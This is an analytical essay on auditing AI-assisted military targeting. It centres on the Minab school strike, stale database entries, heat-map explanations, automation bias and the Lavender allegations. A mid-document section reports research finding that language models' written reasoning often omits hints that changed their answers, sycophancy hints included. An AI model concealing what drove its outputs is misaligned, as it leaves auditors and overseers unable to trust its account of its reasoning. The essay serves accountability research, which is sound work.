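The Pentagon has investigated the strike but apparently not published the result. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, ordered the inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it, according to a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The findings went to Central Command for review in April. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold them until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No release had come to light by mid-November. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) still relied on "the available evidence" when it assessed the strike's legality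 on 17 November.

Satellite images and videos are the strongest part of that evidence because outsiders can check them. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath. Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the adjacent compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

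The US has conceded very little in official statements. President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had hit the school. In June, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, he said that "mistakes are made" but that he did not think the US was responsible. The few named American witnesses mostly describe how targeting works in general. Nearly everything about the database and the software comes from people who spoke anonymously, many of them to Bloomberg.

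Three of the press reports also rely on the same investigation, which Bloomberg published in September, so on most points they count as one source. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, describes the investigation in detail, and Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express also report its findings.

The number of dead is also uncertain, partly because Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet. The Associated Press collected several counts in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. DeCamp (2026) reports the local prosecutor's figure in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, Middle East Eye reports the foreign ministry's, and Just Security's early legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, gives another.

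| Whose count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Minab on the day, relayed by a resident | At least 108 | Not given |
| Iranian state media | About 150 the next day, later 168 | Not given |
| Iran's foreign ministry spokesman | 168 | All 168, by his wording |
| Just Security, in March | At least 165 | Not given |
| Minab's prosecutor, in early April | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
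| Amnesty International | 156 | More than 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 identified |
| Bloomberg, in June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg, in September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Airwars has the best-documented count, having spent months establishing the names of 157 of the dead. The figure of 168 has nevertheless remained in use. Iran's footballers wore it on pins at the World Cup after the prosecutor had put the final toll at 156.

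The number of missiles is also disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that two hit the school, while Just Security counts three on the whole compound. The Associated Press could not verify how many struck the building.

### The site changed and the entry did not

The history of the school building can be traced without anonymous sources. The building was once part of the neighbouring base. It was fenced off and converted more than a decade ago, according to the Associated Press, which studied satellite images and open-source maps. Commercial images that Torpey describes suggest that the dividing walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

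In 2019, an intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the Minab site and noted them in a digital tool, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the US develops targets, and the note never reached commanders. Over the following years, others reviewed the same building several times, but nobody corrected its database entry.

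Accounts differ on what the analyst understood. Bloomberg reported that the analyst remarked on "changes". The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years ago. A simple text search could have found the remark if it contained the word "school" and the search covered that tool. If the remark mentioned only a new wall and gate, a later reader would still have had to work out what they meant.

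According to the New York Times, targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. Taken literally, this means the images dated from about 2019, when the pitch and the painted walls were already there, so the age of the imagery may explain less than it seems to. The official images may have been less clear than the commercial ones, or the figure of seven years may be approximate. People who believed they were looking at a naval building may also have paid little attention to the playground.

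### MIDB and its late replacement

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), for which the Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible. It dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its content by hand. Under Pentagon targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 and seen by Bloomberg, MIDB is still the authoritative source on military facilities worldwide and the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists.

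A no-strike list names places that forces must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. Planners can check a target against the list, but the check fails if the school was never recorded on it. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date and that the office stopped updating it after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. Bryant is one of the few witnesses to speak under his own name, but he was describing the list in general, not the entry for Minab.

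The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs", as quoted by the Los Angeles Times. The planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which would automate more of the work, is years behind schedule. The two systems now run side by side, but authoritative targeting data still rely on MIDB.

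Updating old entries takes a lot of work, former officials told Bloomberg. In the mid-2010s, staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the system because some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. A similar effort for several thousand targets in North Korea began in 2017, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. For the opening attack on Iran, by contrast, planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express.

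When Bloomberg asked about MIDB's deficiencies and the mislabelled school, the Defense Intelligence Agency did not address either directly. A spokesperson said the agency's analysts draw on all intelligence sources and work closely with the commands.

### Through Central Command and Maven

Public accounts only outline how the entry got from the database to the day's target list. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, says the compound was probably on a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike if they followed normal practice, which is what the former officers who spoke to Albergotti were describing.

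Doctrine also gives commanders an optional step called target vetting, in which officials consider new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. The analyst's remark should have been considered at this step. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to omit the step before the first day of a campaign. Central Command checked targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it remains unclear whether the command used target vetting.

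PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) cites CNN for the claim that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. PressTV is an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in the story, so the claim needs support from other sources. If it is true, the system had recorded that some entries were old, and people failed to use that information properly.

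According to anonymous officials cited by Bloomberg, staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours now took minutes. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then approved the site and remained highly confident in its military label. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed it before the launch. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

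### Competing explanations

Albergotti's sources blame people and their records. They say analysts overlooked changes in the satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, has publicly taken a similar view. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting as a career had withered over two decades.

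The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September accept that the intelligence was bad and the imagery old, but they also blame over-reliance on Maven. Some staff at Central Command expected the system to flag stale records or contradictions. It is unclear why they expected this. Shanahan had given Albergotti a similar warning in March about people becoming "overly reliant on machine outputs".

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data.

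All three accounts could be true. Analysts may have left a false entry in the database, Maven may have processed it as designed, and users may have assumed that Maven had checked the entry when it had not. The disagreement is about what the reviewers would have done without Maven. Reliance on the software contributed to the deaths if they would otherwise have opened newer images, but it made little difference if they would have trusted the label anyway. Maven's training material and a record of what its screens showed about the age of the entry would help to settle this, but neither is public. All sides also have interests at stake, since Palantir has contracts to protect and the officials had a part in the decision.

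Press reports about Claude, Anthropic's language model, conflict more sharply. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, citing unnamed sources from March, says Claude may have designated the school based on outdated intelligence. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and adds that such models are far from able to make targeting decisions.

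Some of the conflict may come from the word "suggest", which can mean that software finds a target nobody had listed or that it ranks targets people have already entered. If Bloomberg's officials are right that staff supplied the school site as a candidate, Maven did the latter. That would also fit Albergotti's remark that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, since the Minab compound was a fixed site already on file. Determining whether Claude processed the entry would require its logs.

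### A correct computation on a false entry

Suppose Central Command had kept as full a record of this strike as the imaginary unit kept of the lorry. An investigator could open the site's entry as it stood that day, the version of Maven, the ranking, every screen and every approval. The hash chain would be intact. Replaying the ranking would give the same result, and a naval facility about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz is a plausible target for the first day of a war with Iran. Every step would follow correctly from the one before, even though the site's entry, the first input, would be false.

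Tracing the entry back to its origin might not expose the error either. In the lorry case, the investigator only had to open Report B's provenance to see that it repeated Report A. At Minab, the trail would probably lead to someone who had correctly classified the building as part of a base at the time. The entry became false later, without anyone changing it, and the evidence against it was in another tool that the entry did not link to. A trace of operational data therefore has to include both the evidence behind an entry and any newer evidence that contradicts it.

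A database entry needs at least two dates, one for the latest evidence and one for the latest review. If an analyst reviewed the site in 2024 but looked only at a picture from 2016, then by 2026 the review would be two years old and the evidence ten. A database that displayed only the review date would make the entry look current, and each further review of the same picture would make it look more recent. The several reviews after 2019 might have had this effect, but the available accounts do not describe which dates users saw.

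Errors accumulate as a target list ages because sites change use, even if every entry was originally correct. If 1% of sites changed use each year (an invented rate), a list of 1,000 accurate entries would contain about 10 wrong ones after a year and about 68 after seven. Adding reviewers does little to catch these errors if they all start from the same label. If an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a commander each approve a target because the database lists it as a naval facility, all three approvals rest on the same piece of evidence.

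If the age of the evidence were recorded, an auditor could also check whether it was recent enough, but only if a rule set a limit. A command could, for instance, require an image less than six months old for every building on a list of planned targets, and the software could leave any entry without one unranked. When vetting is optional, an auditor might find that the staff had examined nothing newer than 2019 and still be unable to say that they had broken the vetting procedure. Whether they broke the law is a separate question, and a UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

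### Would an automated check have caught it?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can read far more than a rushed analyst can, and an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against public sources such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. The school had a website, a map entry and a visible playground, so such a check would very probably have produced a warning.

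Yet the military already had some of the technology. Albergotti's sources describe computer vision that compares satellite images for changes, but reviewers usually requested it after noticing an anomaly themselves. Nobody has established whether anyone requested it for Minab, and people who trusted the label would have had no reason to. To avoid this problem, an automated check would have to run on every target by default.

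Anonymous sources say that after the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, and that these tools have already caught some anomalies. The available accounts include no counts of correct warnings, missed errors or false alarms.

Whether such a tool works under pressure could depend on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have the wrong label and the tool flags 9 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 990, analysts have about 59 warnings to examine. At 20 minutes each, that is about 20 hours of work, which a small team could finish in a day. But military bases often have clinics, shops or schools beside them, so a comparison with public maps might flag 30% of the correct targets. The team would then have about 306 warnings to examine, which would take 102 hours, and only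 one in 34 would point to a wrong label. An enemy could cause more false alarms by adding fake schools to public maps.

The tools also depend on the databases they can read. A program connected only to MIDB would not have found the 2019 remark, however capable its model. If commanders did bypass warnings about old intelligence, as PressTV claims, they might have bypassed an extra warning too. Language models can also introduce errors. Torpey mentions a chatbot that invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship.

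The broader claim that AI has made American targeting more accurate has even less support. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in deaths after the military adopted AI would not prove that AI caused it, since the number and type of strikes may have changed too. To test the new tools, the Pentagon could run them on old target lists whose errors are now known and publish how many of those errors the tools find. It should also require each check to record the databases searched and the dates of the images used. Otherwise, staff may read "no inconsistency found" as proof that a target is military when the tool has only compared one old entry with another.

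## Whether the reasons behind a recommendation and its approval can be recovered

The invented record of the lorry strike shows that the model gave a load of irrigation pipes a score of 0.91 for "rocket launcher", and that the analyst confirmed the label six seconds after opening the image. It does not include the reasons for either, which an investigator would want. The model is a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern image recognition, and such programs do not store reasons for their outputs. The analyst may have had reasons, or may simply have trusted the yellow box.

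### What a neural network leaves behind

Older weapons software is easier to examine. According to ARI, a US advocacy group, systems such as Aegis and Patriot run on fixed IF-THEN instructions, so engineers can in principle trace why a given input produced a given output. For example, a rule might classify an object as a missile if it descends faster than a certain speed. If the system then mistakes a jet for a missile, engineers can find that rule and the speed reading that satisfied it.

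A neural network has no such line. It turns the image into numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce a score. During training, a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce errors on labelled examples. Nobody writes a rule for recognising launchers, and no single weight represents one.

The unit could save every intermediate number from the night of the strike and repeat the calculation exactly. It would then have a complete record of how the model calculated 0.91, but the record would consist of millions of multiplications, none of them labelled as being about pipes or launch rails. Afterwards, someone would still have to work out a reason that a person can test.

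### Heat maps for an image classifier

Feature-attribution methods are meant to recover the reasons behind a recommendation by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For an image, the result is usually a heat map that highlights the most influential parts. The simplest method covers one part of the image at a time and measures how far the model's score falls.

Suppose, far more simply than in any real model, that the lorry's score depends on whether three things are visible: the pipes (P), the cab (C) and the road (R). Each counts as 1 when visible and 0 when covered. The model computes

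z = 3P + C + 0.3R − 2

and turns z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

| Part covered | z | Score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 0.91 | – |
| Pipes | −0.7 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Cab | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Road | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

The heat map would be brightest over the pipes, but without the cab the score would have fallen just below the alert threshold of 0.80.

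Covering parts of the picture one at a time can miss the cause. If the lorry carries two bundles of pipes and the model responds to whichever looks more like a launch rail, covering either bundle alone leaves the score at 0.91. The map would show neither bundle as important, although covering both would lower the score to 0.33. A grey patch also makes the picture unlike anything in the training data, so part of any fall in the score may come from the patch itself.

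Gradient methods calculate how quickly the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, so they don't need the patch. But when a score is already close to 1, small changes to the pixels hardly affect it, and the gradient can be near zero even for the object that produced the score.

Researchers can't check a heat map against the model's true reasons, because nobody knows them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues instead replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever the network has learned, and drew the maps again. A map that depends on what the model learned should change a great deal. Some methods passed, but others produced nearly the same map as before, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. An investigator who used one of the failed methods on the lorry would see the outline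 of the pipes highlighted whether or not the pipes had affected the score.

Even an accurate heat map shows only where the evidence was, not whether the model responded to the pipes' length, their spacing or the shadow they cast. The map is most useful as a source of guesses to test on other images. Engineers could collect 200 pictures of lorries carrying pipes and 200 of lorries carrying other loads. If the model raised an alert for 60 of the first group and 4 of the second, the engineers would have good evidence that pipes cause false alarms, even if the heat map that prompted the test was poor.

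### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Language models seem to offer a better record, because many of them write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. If the model that summarised the reports on the lorry had produced one, an investigator could read it, but it would be useful as evidence only if it included what influenced the summary.

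To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint added to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues used this design in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a larger study with the same kinds of hint, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

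Young tested 12 models whose weights are publicly available on 498 questions from two standard exams. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. In those cases, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). A model's training type and family predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

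Acknowledgement rates also depended on the kind of hint, and were only 53.9% for hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young summarises, found an even larger difference when they gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The acknowledgement rate was 94.6% for harmful hints and less than 2% for helpful ones. This is a problem for audits of targeting because a misleading influence may well look helpful, such as a neighbouring unit's note that it has seen launchers on the same road.

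Recovering the reasons also depends on which text the unit saves. In a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' "thinking" text but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised, though short final answers may also leave little room for an acknowledgement. Either way, a log that keeps only the summary the commander read would lose most of the acknowledgements.

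These percentages depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ranking of individual models may therefore be less reliable than the general finding that models often leave out what influenced them.

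*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that leaving out a hint makes a model's written reasoning unfaithful. A model might consider answer C first because of a hint, then find real arguments for C and accept them. Its written reasoning would leave out the hint but still describe steps that led to the answer. A model may also mention a hint that had no influence, so searching the reasoning for mentions of the hint can mislead. The paper tests three fairly small models with the hint that "A Stanford professor thinks" a certain answer is correct.

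An auditor is often looking for the part that an incomplete explanation leaves out, even if it is reasonable to distinguish such an explanation from a false one. Suppose the prompt for the lorry summary had included a remark from headquarters that launchers were likely on that road. The model might have written sensible paragraphs about the image and the two reports without mentioning the remark. An investigator would not have to rely on the model's own account, because they could find the remark in the logged prompt and run the model many times with and without it to see how much it changed the summary.

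Written reasoning can still provide leads. Baker and colleagues, also cited by Young, argue that it may remain informative for monitoring even when it does not fully match the computation. If the text states that the model counted one report twice, the investigator can check for that error. A factor's absence from the text is much weaker evidence that it had no influence. For the model in Young's study that mentioned hints least often, the reasoning omitted the hint in about 60% of cases where the hint changed the answer.

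### Tested error rates as an alternative

One could conclude from this that an audit should ignore explanations. If the unit has logged the input, and testers have measured how often the model is wrong on similar inputs, the auditor can judge whether it was reasonable to rely on the model. People trust altimeters on this basis without understanding how they work. Error rates are also harder to embellish than written reasoning.

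This works only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. In ARI's example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. Such a model would give wrong answers with high scores, and neither the operator nor the system could reliably detect the errors at the time.

The proportion of real targets in an area also affects how many of a model's alerts are correct. Suppose a model detects 95% of launchers and raises false alarms for 2% of other lorries. In a test with 500 launchers and 500 other lorries, it would raise 475 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so 98% of its alerts would be correct. If only one lorry in 200 on a real road were a launcher, 20,000 lorries would produce 95 correct alerts and 398 false ones. Only 19% of the alerts would be correct, even though the model's detection and false alarm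 rates were the same as in the test. An auditor therefore needs to know what share of alerts proved correct in conditions like those of the strike.

Such figures may be hard to obtain. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon has sharply cut its agency-wide efforts to test major weapons systems and assess risks to civilians. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, described another difficulty on 16 September 2026 at a US congressional hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. According to Military Times, he said that systems based on statistics can produce very different outputs after small changes in the input. A good average can hide a narrow set of images on which the model almost always fails, and images of lorries with pipes may be such a set.

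Explanations are useful at that point. Engineers can use the hypothesis about pipes to choose which images to retest, which they could not do from an error rate of 2%, and the unit can use it to search past strikes for lorries with similar loads. Auditors should therefore give most weight to tested error rates and logged inputs when judging whether the unit was right to rely on the model. Explanations mainly help to find the cause of an error and other cases of it, and only after someone has tested them.

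### Asking the officer instead

Officers can't reliably explain their decisions either, so it may seem unfair to demand reliable explanations from software. The analyst might sincerely tell an inquiry that they saw a launcher because the pipes were spaced like launch rails, when they had accepted the word "launcher" on the screen before thinking about spacing. People often construct reasons after a decision. They also forget, and they have an interest in looking careful.

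The usual reply is that people can be questioned and punished. An inquiry can interview the analyst and the commander separately, compare their accounts with the log, and ask questions that neither expected. Anyone who lies risks losing their career or going to prison. When an investigator asks a language model why it wrote a summary, it produces new text that may be no better than the original explanation, and it can't be punished if that text is false.

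This reply is only partly convincing. The threat of punishment gives the analyst a reason to take care before approving a recommendation, but also a reason to lie about it afterwards. Investigators can also test a model in ways they can't test an officer, such as running the same case a thousand times with one detail changed. Punishment matters more to the separate legal question of who is accountable for the decision than to whether anyone can recover the reasons for it.

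The commission opened its hearing with the case of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader who came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. No sensor log would have recorded what Ellison saw, so anyone who wants to know why he held fire has to ask him and decide whether to believe his answer.

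### Automation bias

President Trump told *Time* magazine in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions, Good Morning America reported. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A log can easily show whether a person approved a strike. But Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

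Automation bias is one reason an approval may mean little. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events when it gave no warning, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. The lorry analyst's click resembles the second error. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old records, and assuming that records were current because Maven hadn't flagged them would be an example of the first.

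*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment on a military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including Sweden, Australia, China and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft.

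In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the survey described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was correct in half of these versions and wrong in the other half. In the control rounds, participants got no advice and kept their first answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, and holding other factors constant, the probability of switching was 19% for participants least familiar with the technology, 29% for those with medium familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern by suggesting that a little knowledge produces overconfidence. Participants followed a human described as well tested more often than an AI described the same way, but they followed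 an AI described as still in testing more often than a human still in testing.

Half of the advice was right, so switching answers was not necessarily a mistake. The participants also had good reason to seek help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, and guessing between friend and enemy would give 2.5. Horowitz and Kahn counted how often people with little confidence in their own ability switched from a wrong answer to a right one rather than the reverse. Among those with the least background in AI, about half of these switches were improvements, no better than following the advice blindly. The share rose to nearly 70% among those with the most background. Training might produce the same improvement, but the survey can't prove it, because people who already know about AI may differ from others in many ways.

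Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a fair substitute for the relatively junior staff who identify aircraft. This seems doubtful for imagery analysts, who have far more practice but also work long shifts and answer to superiors who want targets. The experiment shows that people's willingness to follow advice varies with what they know and what someone tells them about the adviser, but it can't provide an error rate for a targeting cell.

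In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification software of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures and say that a habit of leaving the system in its automated settings made them worse.

### The claims about Lavender

The best-known allegation of hasty review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham reported the allegation in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, and the Lantos commission later accepted his article for its hearing record. His sources, Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

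The Israeli military denied this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described its software as a tool for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts disagree more about the analysts' review than about the software. "A database that combines intelligence" and "a system that marks suspects" could both describe the same program. A log of what analysts opened, and for how long, would do much to show whether they examined each person independently, but neither side has published one. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from a European think tank, also lists Lavender among the Israeli systems used across the targeting process, but its account of these systems draws on investigative reporting, so it adds little independent support.

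If Abraham's figures are right, the system would have wrongly marked about 100 people on a list of 1,000. Checking whether each person was a man would catch the women among those 100 and nobody else. Spending ten minutes on each check wouldn't fix this, because the check doesn't address whether the person belongs to an armed group.

### Eighty-six seconds per target

Similar arithmetic often appears in arguments about the war with Iran, where US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets one at a time over 24 hours, without breaks, would have about 86 seconds for each.

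Staff prepare many targets before a war begins. If 800 of the 1,000 targets struck in a day were ready in advance, one team would have just over seven minutes to review each of the remaining 200. Ten teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each. The number of strikes in a day therefore can't show that the reviews were careless.

The presence of ten teams also does not show that the reviews were careful. If all the targets go to one officer for final approval, that officer has 86 seconds for each on the day, however many analysts worked on them before. A target approved weeks in advance may also need a fresh check, and the entry for the Minab school had passed several reviews. A useful calculation would need the number of people at each stage and the date of each review, but the Pentagon has published neither.

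Reports from Ukraine also give decision times without the number of targets checked. Mysyshyn said that AI had cut decisions there from hours to minutes, and The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* gives a time of under 30 minutes for command decisions. Half an hour could be ample time to check one vehicle but far too little to check a long list of targets.

### Records of a real review

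The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), which 49 specialists helped to write, distinguishes nominal from genuine human agency and provides a definition that an auditor could use to check an approval. Under its definition, a person exercises agency over an AI system by understanding and reasonably foreseeing what it will do, deliberating and deciding in time, and being able to act in a way that affects its use. Training records bear on whether the person understood the system. Several other records bear on whether the person deliberated and whether their decision had any effect.

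The time spent on a review is the easiest evidence to collect. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. The lorry analyst, who took six, would have met that standard. A minimum time can prevent an instant click, but people may just wait for the button to become active. Review time is better evidence of a poor review than of a good one. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 72 seconds for a 300-word summary, so an approval after ten seconds shows that nobody read it all. If approval takes ten minutes, the reviewer may only have been interrupted.

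A log of the sources the reviewer opened helps a good deal in reconstructing an approval. The commander in the lorry case opened the summary but neither of the two reports, so could not have noticed that one repeated the other. For a building on an old target list, the obvious check is whether anyone opened a recent image. The log can't prove that a reviewer read a document closely, but it can disprove a claim to have checked one that was never opened.

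A rejection rate describes many decisions together. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases, as Abraham's sources claimed of Lavender, and reviewers reject 5 of 1,000 recommendations. About 100 of the recommendations were wrong, so reviewers approved about 95 wrong ones even if all five rejections were correct. The calculation needs an independent estimate of the system's error rate, because a very accurate system should also have a low rejection rate. The calculation can also mislead once reviewers know about it, since they could reject a few targets at random to look attentive.

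Planted test cases avoid this problem. Supervisors add recommendations that they know to be wrong, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers catch. They need to include correct recommendations too, or a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. If a team catches 60 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. If it catches 6 of 10, the range is roughly 30% to 90%, so an auditor can learn little from so few cases.

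A planted target might reach a weapon, so such tests are safest on a separate copy of the system during exercises. But reviewers who know they are in an exercise may take more care than usual. Mysyshyn asked for tests under realistic time pressure that also check whether operators can interrupt the system. A unit could run them without warning during ordinary shifts if the software made it impossible to send a planted case beyond the review screen.

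Drawing on the design of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the platform could also hide the model's label on a random sample of images until the analyst had entered one. The log would then show the analyst's own judgement and whether it changed after the model's answer appeared. This takes longer than confirming a label, so a unit would probably do it for only a small share of images. If analysts nearly always abandoned their own answer for the model's, even when theirs later proved right, the unit would have direct evidence of automation bias among its staff.

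A reviewer can also do all of this carefully and still apply a bad rule. In Airwars's fictional strike, the system classed anyone who scored 7 or more as a member of the enemy army. An analyst could verify Christo's score of 7 without asking whether 7 should mean membership. Mysyshyn told the commission that if people assumed certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI would not correct them. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace added that if commanders decide how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within that limit. An audit of the approval therefore has to include the people who set the cut-off, who may never have seen the target.

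### Auditing approvals after the fact

All these measures are more informative when auditors can compare the reviews with what the strikes hit. Feldstein asked the commission to what extent the Pentagon was "collecting data and verifying the target accuracy" of its thousands of strikes. He proposed reviews after operations to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets correctly and whether their errors had contributed to civilian deaths. Chapa warned that complex systems can make it hard to reconstruct how a particular recommendation arose. Feldstein's reviews would still be possible in such cases, because a reviewer can discover that the lorry carried pipes, and that the analyst took six seconds, without knowing why the model scored the lorry at 0.91.

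Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA suggested adding AI involvement to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties. The law requires the report to cover investigations and efforts to prevent harm, but not whether AI contributed to an incident. A yes-or-no answer would help count cases, though it would soon become uninformative if nearly every strike passed through a platform such as Maven. The report would be more useful if it also gave the stage at which the software was involved and how much time reviewers spent.

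The Pentagon may not be able to collect such data. In May 2026, its inspector general found that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost or reassigned staff and that its senior steering committee no longer met. Funding had also ended for the platform meant to manage data on civilian harm.

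## Auditing the quality of large training data sets

The log of the lorry strike records which training data were used for version 4.2 of the vision model, but not whether those data were good. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile using a sensor at an oblique angle. When given images of several missiles from a nearly vertical angle, the program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

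Anyone who had compared the training images with the new sensor's view could have predicted trouble. Most data sets are harder to check because nobody can inspect them in full. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. Manson told The Wire China that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

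### What a data audit must establish

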